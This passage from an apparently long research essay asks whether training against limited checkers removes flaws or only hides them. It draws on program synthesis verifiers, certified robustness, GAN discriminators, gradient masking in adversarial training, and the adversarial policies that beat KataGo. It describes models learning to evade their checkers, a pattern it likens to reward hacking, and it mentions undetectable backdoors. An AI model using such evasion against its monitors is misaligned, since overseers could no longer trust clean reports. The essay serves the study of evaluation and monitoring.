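2. **Fooling the checker stays harder than behaving well.** The true flaw rate should remain low when training runs for much longer. A late rise would suggest that the model had eventually found a disguise.
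3. **The checker misses little, or misses at random.** A stronger attack or a different kind of checker, kept out of training, should find few flaws in the finished model.
4. **Different checkers have different blind spots.** After training against one of them, the others should still have about the same recall on the new model's flaws.
5. **Training against a frozen probe leaves the model readable.** Researchers should be able to fit a new probe to the finished model and detect whatever flaws remain.

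## What a limited checker can guarantee in principle

The arguments for removal and for evasion both depend on guesses about which solutions training reaches most easily. For some checkers, though, it's possible to prove what a clean report guarantees, regardless of how the optimizer produced its candidate. The proofs below cover verifiers that find every failure, checkers that test a random sample of cases, and checkers that are too small to detect every flaw.

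### Verifiers that find every failure

In counterexample-guided program synthesis, a computer writes a program to fit a specification. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, dates the main ideas to a 2006 paper that he co-wrote. A synthesizer proposes a program that works on a short list of inputs, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program breaks the specification. If the verifier finds one, that input joins the list, and the next program must work on every input listed. This rules out every program that fails on the new input, including the one just tested. The loop stops when the verifier finds no input that breaks the specification.

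A complete verifier finds a failing input whenever one exists. It can seldom do this by trying every input. Racket's *Rosette Essentials*, a guide to a synthesis tool, gives an example function that finds the midpoint of two 32-bit integers. The function passes four spot tests but fails when the sum of two large integers is too big for 32 bits, a bug that went unnoticed for years in widely used C and Java code. Testing every legal pair would take about 2.3 billion billion tests. Verifiers can instead turn the program into a logical formula that covers all inputs, and use a solver to look for an input that makes the formula false.

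With a complete verifier, the loop can only end in a program that meets the specification. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, note that the loop always ends if there are finitely many possible programs, since every round eliminates at least one. With infinitely many, it may run forever. They also proved that using a verifier that always reports the smallest failing input doesn't let the loop solve any problem it couldn't solve with an ordinary complete verifier.

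Now suppose the task is to square a whole number, the verifier tests only the inputs 0 to 15, and the list starts with the input 2.

| Round | Inputs on the list | Proposed program | Verifier that tests 0 to 15 | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2x | Fails on 3 | Fails on 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 5x − 6 | Fails on 0 | Fails on 0 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 0 | x², keeping only the last 8 bits | Finds nothing, so the loop stops | Fails on 16 |
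| 4 | 2, 3, 0, 16 | x² | Not reached | Finds nothing, so the loop stops |

Eight bits can hold numbers up to 255, so the square of 15 (225) fits but the square of 16 (256) doesn't. The program from round 3 is therefore right on all sixteen inputs that the limited verifier tests and wrong on every larger input.

If the synthesizer had tried shorter programs first, it would have proposed x² in round 3, and the limited verifier would have given the same clean report. That report proves only that the program works from 0 to 15. Whether it works beyond that range depends on which programs the synthesizer tends to propose. This is Nanda's "path of least resistance" again, but without a neural network.

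Solar-Lezama explains that Sketch, a program synthesis tool, tests whole-number inputs only from 0 to 31 unless the user changes the range, and never tests negative ones. Sketch also follows each loop for only a fixed number of repetitions, and counts it as a failure if an input needs more. If it ignored those inputs instead, he writes, the synthesizer could too easily solve a problem by producing a program whose loops run past the limit. The synthesizer would then evade the verifier just by searching for a program that passes. Counting those inputs as failures prevents this, but it also rejects some correct programs.

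Longer lists of tests don't always help. Solar-Lezama gives the example of choosing a constant c so that x never equals y + c. No constant works for all x and y, but some constant works for any finite list of pairs. A verifier that tests a fixed list will approve a wrong answer however long the list is, while a complete verifier will keep rejecting constants until none are left. He adds that the method works best when a faulty program fails on many inputs, whereas here each constant fails on only one value of x for each y.

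Even a complete verifier checks only what is in the specification. Solar-Lezama shows how hard it is to specify sorting. If the only rule is that the output must be in order, a program can turn [3, 2, 4, 2, 1] into [5, 5, 5, 5, 5]. Requiring every output number to come from the input still allows [3, 3, 3, 3, 3], and requiring every input number to appear in the output as well still allows [1, 2, 3, 4, 4]. The specification must also require each number to appear as many times in the output as in the input.

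### Certified robustness

An attack program that finds no adversarial examples for an image classifier may have missed some, but a certificate proves that none exist within a stated distance of a given image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) obtains such certificates by adding random noise to many copies of an image, classifying each copy and taking the most common answer. A small change to the image can't alter the mix of noisy copies much, so an answer that wins by a wide margin must still win after any small enough change.

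The guaranteed radius is R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the most common answer and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 90% and 10%, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.64. A radius of 1 would cover an attacker changing one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255 each.

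The formula holds no matter how developers trained the classifier. Even a classifier trained to maximize the radius can get a large one only by being stable under noise. The remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and kept the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1%.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their method gave a correct, certified answer for 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removed the sampling error by building a network whose output can't change faster than its input. With 2 billion parameters, the network reached 22.4% at radius 1. So certificates now work on large networks, but they still cover a minority of images at radius 1.

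A certificate also doesn't cover changes outside the radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that any larger change would fool some classifier with the same probabilities. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends certificates to models that take both images and text, but it covers only the images and acknowledges that no set of certified changes includes everything an attacker might do.

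The certified property may be the wrong one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87%, provided that no pixel changed by more than 40% of the full brightness range. Changes within that limit can turn some digits into others, such as a 3 into a 5, and a classifier that satisfies the certificate must still label that 5 a 3. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of images that a program had altered within the limit, and on 12% of images altered by hand.

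The proof was correct in every case, but it was about pixel distance, which is a poor measure of how similar two images look to people. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a distance measure matching human judgment is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. So for this kind of task, writing the right specification is no easier than solving the original problem.

### Passing a random sample of tests

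Most checkers can test a candidate on only some cases. If those cases are random, passing all of them still limits how often the candidate can fail, even when an optimizer chose it from a large set.

Let H be the set of candidates the optimizer can choose from, |H| their number and n the number of random tests. Take a candidate that fails on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It passes a single test with probability less than 1 − ε, and passes all n with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| candidates this bad, so the probability that any of them passes every test is at most |H| × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives:

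ε = ln(|H|/δ)/n

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes all n tests has a failure rate of at most ln(|H|/δ)/n, where |H| is the number of candidates. With 2²⁰ candidates (about a million), 10,000 tests and δ = 0.01, ln(|H|/δ) is about 18.5, so the bound is about 0.18%.

The same 10,000 tests would give a limit of about 0.05% for a single candidate chosen in advance, so letting the optimizer choose from a million candidates makes the guarantee only about four times weaker. The guarantee holds however the optimizer chooses, even if it searches for a bad candidate that passes, because the calculation already allows for the worst choice. This is a better argument for removal than any guess about which behavior is easier to learn, but it holds only under strict conditions.

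The set of candidates has to be fixed before anyone draws the tests. If a developer reuses the tests while writing new candidates, one of those candidates could store the 10,000 right answers. The set also has to be small enough to keep the number of tests practical. A neural network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so this formula would require about a trillion tests to guarantee a failure rate below 1%. Such a network may still fail rarely, but this calculation can't guarantee that with fewer tests.

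The tests must also be drawn at random from the inputs the system will receive in use. Programmers usually write the tests for program repair by hand, so passing 100 of them doesn't establish a failure rate.

Even good random tests only guarantee how a program performs on average, so rare failures can survive. If x and y are random 32-bit numbers, a bad constant in Solar-Lezama's example fails about once in 4.3 billion pairs. The chance that 10,000 tests would catch it is about 1 in 430,000. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that checks a loan classifier on randomly chosen cases. The check can show that the classifier is accurate overall, but it will miss wrong decisions on unusual applications. This matters most when someone is deliberately looking for those applications.

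The most serious limitation for this debate is that the formula counts only failures the checker detects. If a candidate gives wrong answers 30% of the time, all of a kind the checker accepts, it will pass any number of tests. More tests solve the problem of checking too few cases but not that of accepting wrong answers, and a developer can't tell from the formula which problem a checker has.

### Checkers that are too small

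A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. The discriminator is an in-loop checker that keeps learning as the generator improves. The goal of training is a generator whose images the discriminator can distinguish from real ones no better than by guessing.

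Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a generator can satisfy the discriminator with images less varied than real ones. If the discriminator has p parameters, a generator with only about p log p/ε² distinct images can keep the discriminator's average scores on real and generated images within ε of each other. The formula leaves out a constant, so it shows how the number of images grows but not the exact number. Doubling the size of the discriminator slightly more than doubles the number of images.

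The proof is similar to the one for random tests, but with a count of checkers instead of candidates. If a generator only reproduces m real images picked at random, any one discriminator's average score on those images will probably be close to its average on all real images, just as a poll of a random sample is usually close to the views of the whole population. The chance of a large gap shrinks exponentially as m grows. With enough images, the sum of these chances over every possible discriminator is less than one, so there must be some set of m images for which the gap is small for every discriminator.

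Suppose there are 2²⁰ discriminators (about a million), each giving scores from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, shows that some collection of fewer than 730 images satisfies all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about mixtures of generators, where the number of generators needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of discriminators. There are infinitely many possible neural networks, because their weights can vary continuously. But networks with nearly the same weights give nearly the same scores, so Arora and colleagues could treat the networks as a finite set.

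Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size. A new discriminator of the same size and design wouldn't help either, because the theorem covers all discriminators of that kind. A held-out checker can therefore have the same blind spot even if it is completely independent of the training.

The theorem shows that such a generator can exist, but Arora and colleagues note that training might not find it. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) tested real GANs for this problem using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 366 possible dates. In general, repeats become likely once a sample reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. So if a few hundred generated images usually include a repeat, the generator can probably produce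 only a limited number of distinct images.

Arora and Zhang generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs for duplicates by eye. With a common type of GAN trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests the GAN could produce fewer than 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, which is less variety than in the training photographs. The duplicates weren't copies of those photographs, so a check for memorized images would not have revealed the problem.

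A different GAN was trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles. Duplicates appeared in batches of about 50 images for cars or frogs and about 500 for airplanes or ships. By the same calculation, this GAN could produce roughly 2,500 distinct cars and 250,000 distinct airplanes.

The test can mislead if a generator produces one image very often and is otherwise diverse, though Arora and Zhang would count that as a fault too. The test also needs sharp images. Arora and Zhang couldn't tell whether two blurry faces from another kind of generator were the same, and their results on bedrooms were inconclusive.

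They also trained GANs with eight sizes of discriminator, and the variety of the images grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before leveling off. This fits the theorem, though they call it a crude first test. But a GAN variant called ALI, with a discriminator of about the same size, needed batches of about 1,000 faces to produce duplicates half the time, which suggests about a million distinct faces. A different training method therefore gave about six times as much variety with a checker of similar size.

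These GANs are evidence for the weaker argument that flaws survive when the checker doesn't reward removing them. The generators learned to make realistic faces, which the discriminator rewarded, but the discriminator did little to reward variety. The birthday test could detect the lack of variety because it compares images with each other, while the discriminator scores them one at a time.

A flaw can also go undetected because the checker has limited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. This doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce one.

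## Image classifiers trained against weak and strong attacks

Researchers can train an image classifier against a weak attack program and then test it with a much stronger one. They have done this many times since 2017, so there is good evidence about when training removes a classifier's flaws and when it hides them.

The flaws here are adversarial examples, in this case slightly altered pictures. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures in ten categories, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Each picture is a list of brightness values from 0 to 255, and the usual rule lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, which people seldom notice. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier that had no special training and got 94% of unaltered pictures right. Its accuracy fell to zero under a strong attack that could change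 each value by up to 4, half the usual limit.

### The min-max objective

As a formula, the training goal that Mądry and colleagues set is:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change, with every entry between −8 and 8. The classifier f has weights θ, L is its loss and E is an average over all pictures. The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing δ to make the loss as large as possible. Training solves the outer problem by choosing θ to make that largest loss small. But training only uses the change that the attack program found, so if the program searches badly, training will minimize the loss on pictures that don't produce the largest loss.

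The cheapest program is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every brightness value the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

where ε is the limit, here 8. If the loss changed in a straight line as the brightness values changed, this would be the exact worst case. On a curved loss it can be far off.

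Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. It computes a new gradient after each step and pulls back any value that has moved beyond the limit. Researchers usually start it from a random point within the limit and often run it several times. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2 each, so a round of training took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

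An invented example with a single brightness value shows how the two attacks can differ. Suppose the loss depends on the change as follows, with straight lines between the points:

| Change in brightness | −8 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

At the original picture the loss rises to the right, so FGSM jumps to +8, where the loss is 0.02, lower than with no attack. The true worst case is 3.00, at −8. PGD with steps of 2 also misses this if it starts from the original picture, because it moves to +2, where the loss rises toward the left, then steps back to 0 and repeats. But from any starting point left of −1, it goes all the way to −8. A random start has a 7 in 16 chance of landing there, so the chance that ten random starts all miss is only 0.3%.

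### Two solutions to single-step training

The bend in that example is invented, but training can produce bends like it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that training a flexible model against a single-step attack has at least two different solutions. One is a robust model, in which the flaw has been removed and no permitted change causes a high loss. The other is a model that still has the flaw but evades the attack, because its loss curves so sharply around each picture that the attack produces harmless changes. Both get a good training score, and they compare the second solution to reward hacking.

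They found the second solution in a network called Inception v3, which Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet against a single-step attack in earlier work. They compared it with an ordinary Inception v3. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network got wrong:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained against the single-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| The single-step attack used in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
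| The most harmful single-step attack computed on a different network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| A small random step, then a single gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The network was almost as accurate under the attack it had trained against as it was with no attack. But changes computed on a different network caused more errors, even though computing them requires no knowledge of the trained network's weights. Adding a small random step to the attack raised the error rate to 64.8%. On the trained network, the random step worked better than computing a second gradient, so the gradient near each image was less useful to an attacker than a random direction.

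By a rough estimate from these figures, the training attack's recall fell from 82% of what the better attack found on the ordinary network to 11% on the trained network. On the ordinary network, the single-step training attack added 47.6 percentage points to the 22% of pictures that the network got wrong without an attack, while the better attack, which includes a random step, added 58.0. On the trained network, the two attacks added 4.6 and 42.8 points.

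Training had made the attack produce weaker changes in general. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by computing single-step changes on the trained network and trying them on an undefended one, Inception v4. The undefended network got 31.1% of those pictures wrong, compared with 39.2% when the changes came from the ordinary Inception v3. The trained network had therefore not just memorized the altered pictures it saw in training.

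Every attack in the table fooled the trained network less often than it fooled the ordinary one, and the error rate under the two-step attack fell by 28 points. So the same training run removed some flaws and hid others, and results from the attack used in training couldn't show how much of each had happened.

Improving the checker a little didn't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits against the attack with the random step, and it reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but 18% against a 20-step PGD attack.

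Their remedy was to take some of the attacks from other networks, which stayed fixed throughout. The model in training can't weaken an attack computed on a network it doesn't affect, just as the language model in Goodfire's experiment couldn't change the frozen copy that its probes read. They then tested the result with attacks from networks that hadn't been used in training. The highest error rate fell from 40.8% to 33.4% for Inception v3 and from 34.5% to 27.0% for a larger network. But both remained about as vulnerable as before to multi-step attacks that used their own gradients.

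### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers long regarded single-step training as useless because of results like these. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it can work if the attack starts from a random point anywhere within the limit. They trained several classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested each with a PGD attack of 50 steps and ten random starts:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under PGD |
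|---|---|---|
| Single step of 8 from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Single step of 8 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Single step of 10 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Single step of 16 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Two of these classifiers have no robustness, and a developer could not tell this from their accuracy on unaltered pictures. Single-step training took about 12 minutes and PGD training about 69, so developers have a good reason to want the single-step attack to work.

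A classifier can be fairly robust for much of its training and then lose all of its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training pictures, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model does badly only on new ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) therefore defines it as overfitting to the weaker attack.

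A developer who measures accuracy only against the training attack will see it rise at this point. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* describes a run in which accuracy under a ten-step attack collapsed around epoch 13, just as accuracy under the single-step attack jumped. *ZeroGrad* (2021) also describes a collapse that takes a single epoch, while training accuracy against the single-step attack keeps climbing.

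The collapse has two compatible explanations. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes it to gradient masking, with the model learning to fool the single-step attack much as Tramèr and colleagues described. Wong and colleagues think the training attack covers too few cases. A single step from the original picture changes each brightness value by exactly −8, 0 or +8, so the classifier never trains on changes in between. When they ran PGD on a collapsed classifier, the harmful changes it found tended to lie between these values, whereas on a robust classifier they lay near the limit.

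This would also explain the odd result with steps of 16. From any starting point within the limit, a move of 16 ends at −8 or +8, so the random start adds no variety. The classifier therefore learns from a narrower range of examples, even though the larger step looks like a stronger attack.

A random start doesn't always prevent the collapse. The single-step runs in the table lasted 30 epochs. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) reports a longer run in which a classifier trained with random starts also fell to zero accuracy against strong attacks, after about epoch 70. *ZeroGrad* mentions a finding that brief collapses occur even in successful runs, and that the random noise may help the classifier recover. If so, success depends partly on luck, and a longer run has more chances to fail.

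Wong and colleagues also tried stopping training early if accuracy suddenly dropped under a five-step PGD attack, which they ran on one small batch of training pictures at the end of each epoch. With this rule, the classifier in the first row of the table kept an accuracy of 38.86% under the full 50-step PGD attack, though its accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 71.14%. The five-step attack was now an in-loop checker, because it decided when training stopped. The 50-step attack was still held out, but it is also a PGD attack.

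For handwritten digits, the networks were small enough for their robustness to be calculated exactly. When each pixel could change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, the calculation proved that 96.8% of test digits were safe for a network trained with single steps, and 96.7% for one trained with PGD. A PGD attack had given figures of 97.53% and 97.66%, so it missed flaws in fewer than one digit in a hundred. Single-step training had also worked as well as PGD training, which takes more computation. Both networks had trained with a limit three times as large, but the exact calculation took too long at that limit.

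This result is evidence that optimizing against a weak checker doesn't always hide flaws. Wong and colleagues conclude that developers don't need a strong attack during training, though they still need one to evaluate the result. Without the PGD test, the researchers couldn't have told the classifier with 44% robust accuracy from the one with none.

### Training against a multi-step attack

PGD training has held up much better under outside tests. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own 20-step attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tried to break this defense and eight others, and measured 47% accuracy for PGD training. They wrote that their attacks did not invalidate the original claims.

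Stronger attacks usually find few additional flaws in classifiers trained against PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack tends to be only about one percentage point higher than under a much more thorough set of attacks. If training had hidden many flaws from PGD, the gap should be larger.

But PGD training never produced a classifier in which the attack found no flaws. In 2018, more than half of the test pictures still had adversarial examples, and the training attack could find most of them. These classifiers show that a thorough enough checker can keep most of its recall while the model trains against it, so a developer learns roughly how many flaws are left. They don't show that a developer can trust a checker that finds no flaws.

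The attack does have to run on pictures the classifier didn't train on. Amini and colleagues found that under a strong PGD-type attack, one leading classifier had an accuracy of 93% on its training pictures but 74% on test pictures. The attack could find flaws equally well in both sets, but training had fixed many more of them on the pictures where the attack had exposed them.

### Nine defenses from 2018

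Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were reported to be robust to attackers with full knowledge of the network. They left out two defenses with mathematical proofs and one designed only against attackers without such knowledge. Seven of the nine relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense's design left attackers without a useful gradient to follow. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially, staying within the limits on attackers set in each original paper.

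They distinguish three types of obfuscated gradient:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. In thermometer encoding, a brightness of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes the code 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the code as it was, and a slightly larger one makes it jump, so there is no slope for an attack to follow.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that use randomness, for example by resizing each picture by a random amount. The gradient for one random draw can be a poor guide to the next.
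- **Exploding and vanishing gradients** come from defenses that repeat a calculation many times. The slopes of the repetitions multiply, so if each one halves the gradient, a hundred of them shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

| Defense | Pictures | Type of obfuscated gradient | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
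| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Exploding or vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | Exploding or vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

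The rows aren't a ranking, because the defenses were tested on different images and with different limits. Cascade adversarial training, for instance, scored 15% with about half the usual limit, but the original paper had reported only 16%, so Athalye and colleagues had little to correct. Local intrinsic dimensionality was intended as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defense. The new attack only partly broke Defense-GAN, succeeding 45% of the time.

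PixelDefend originally reported 46% accuracy under attack, and the best input transformations scored over 60%. The researchers who proposed these defenses had generally tested them, but with attacks that the defenses happened to disable. Stochastic activation pruning was tested only against a single-step attack, and the researchers who proposed random resizing had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none exists.

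They also list five warning signs that a defense may be obstructing the attack rather than making the classifier robust:

- A single-step attack does better than a multi-step one. Extra steps should help, so the multi-step attack has probably got stuck.
- An attack that can't see the network's weights does better than one that can.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some pictures. It could replace the whole picture, so it ought to succeed every time.
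- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where an attack that follows gradients finds none.
- Raising the limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

The Inception v3 network that Tramèr and colleagues examined shows the second sign, since images altered to fool another network fooled it more often than images made using its own gradients. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported the same pattern. After adversarial training, a network using the encoding had 80% accuracy under the paper's own attack, but only 67% on images altered to fool a different network.

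### Obstruction by design and by training

People designed these defenses in ways that weaken gradients, sometimes without realizing it. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" to separate such cases from models that learn to mislead an attack, like the one Tramèr and colleagues studied. The six complete failures out of nine show how often competent researchers accepted a clean result from a checker that had stopped working, and a developer could make the same mistake after training. They don't show how often training leads to evasion, because these defenses didn't learn to weaken gradients by training against an attack.

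One version of thermometer encoding adds adversarial training. Because PGD couldn't be run directly on the encoded pictures, the network was trained against a substitute attack written for them. Athalye and colleagues confirmed its 80% accuracy against the substitute, but their own attack reduced it to 30%. A network trained with PGD and no encoding did considerably better. They blame the weakness of the substitute attack, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

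After 2018, other researchers used the five warning signs as a test and argued that a defense without any of them must be robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network and shows none of the five signs. They added it to a standard network for 100 ImageNet categories, with a limit of 4, and compared it with the same network without noise.

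Under a ten-step PGD attack, the network without noise had 50.9% accuracy, and one version with noise had 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%. The noise had made the network less robust, though it had appeared to add almost ten points of accuracy. Popovic and colleagues tried five versions of the defense with two limits, and in all ten cases the averaged attack brought accuracy below that of the plain network. They found the same pattern with a different kind of network and all 1,000 categories. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case, and Popovic and colleagues say the same about averaging.

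This example involves both design and training. People chose to add noise, but adversarial training with the fast single-step method set its strength. Stronger noise would have improved the training score in part by confusing the attack, so training may well have favored it. Popovic and colleagues didn't test this directly.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers responded to these failures by agreeing on a stronger standard test, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks on each picture, and the classifier gets credit only if it withstands all of them. Combining attacks makes the test harder because different attacks fool a classifier on different pictures. If two attacks each fool it on 30 pictures out of 100, and only 10 of these are the same, its accuracy is 70% against either attack alone but 50% against both. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the four attacks as two PGD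 variants, FAB, and Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can expose a classifier that resists other attacks only because its gradients are useless to them.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts the kinds of defense it accepts, to keep out those that merely disable attacks based on gradients, and it invites researchers to submit better attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 of its adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. The newest entry dates from 2024, so the current records are already about two years old:

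| Pictures and limit | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Same model on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary classifier on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, limit 8 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, limit 4 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The CIFAR-10 record is well above the 47% of 2018, under a test at least as thorough. That is strong evidence that training removed flaws, although AutoAttack can still find an adversarial example for one picture in four. Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. Where Bunzel could compare a robust model with an ordinary one of exactly the same design, the average loss was 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the pictures and the type of attack.

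All three records belong to MeanSparse, the method of Amini and colleagues, and there is some reason for caution about them. MeanSparse adds a filter to a classifier that has finished adversarial training. The filter replaces internal values close to their average with that average, which Amini and colleagues say "masks the gradient". They choose the filter's strength by trying several settings and keeping the one that gives the best robustness with little loss of ordinary accuracy, so an attack's results help to select the final model.

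They checked whether the improvement from the MeanSparse filter was real by testing it on a much smaller classifier. Accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 51.6% without the filter and 53.9% with it. An adaptive attack reduced accuracy with the filter to 53.6%, so most of the gain remained. Under Square Attack, the filter raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. It did almost nothing for a classifier without adversarial training, which still scored about 0% at the usual perturbation limit. Thermometer encoding, by contrast, had made an undefended classifier look 50% robust. This difference suggests that MeanSparse isn't just hiding flaws from the attack.

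Nobody appears to have run the adaptive attack on the record-holding models. Even if the attack removed the entire gain, the CIFAR-10 record would drop only to the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached without the filter.

### What the strongest classifiers still get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues trained that model on 300 million computer-generated pictures. To estimate how far the approach could go, they fitted curves to the results of many training runs, varying the size of the model and the number and quality of the pictures. The curves level off at about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model needed.

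Some of the remaining errors may not be flaws. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. They estimate that about one altered picture in ten no longer fits its original label, so a person would also be marked wrong. A classifier that matched human judgment would therefore score about 90%, which puts the current record about 15 points below human performance rather than 25. The certified digit classifier had the same problem, because a permitted change could turn a 3 into a 5.

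The record also covers only one kind of change, in which each brightness value may move by a limited amount. That limit is convenient, but an attacker could instead change a few values a lot, or spread a fixed total change over the picture in any way. Athalye and colleagues cautioned in 2018 that training on one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) measured this on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points when the test takes the worst result over several kinds of change. A leaderboard that ranks each kind separately doesn't show most of that loss.

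## Whether training against one attacker protects against others

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every classifier. A tougher test is to train a new attacker against a system that has finished training against an earlier one. Researchers have done this thoroughly with programs that play the board game Go, and less thoroughly with language models.

### A superhuman program with a simple weakness

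KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though the attacker loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, because KataGo misjudges whether a ring is in danger of capture.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix this. They chose Go because robustness ought to be easy to achieve there. Every game has a winner, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked, as they might with a borderline answer from a language model. General weakness can't explain KataGo's losses. The rules limit which moves an attacker can make each turn, and a defense needn't reduce ordinary skill, since the aim is to win against attackers and ordinary opponents alike.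 The flaw is also simple enough that a person could explain to a beginner how to avoid it.

Their attackers learned by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could query its network for the moves it favored in any position, but had no access to its weights. The outcome depends partly on how much KataGo searches before each move. Go programmers measure this in visits, roughly the number of positions examined, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

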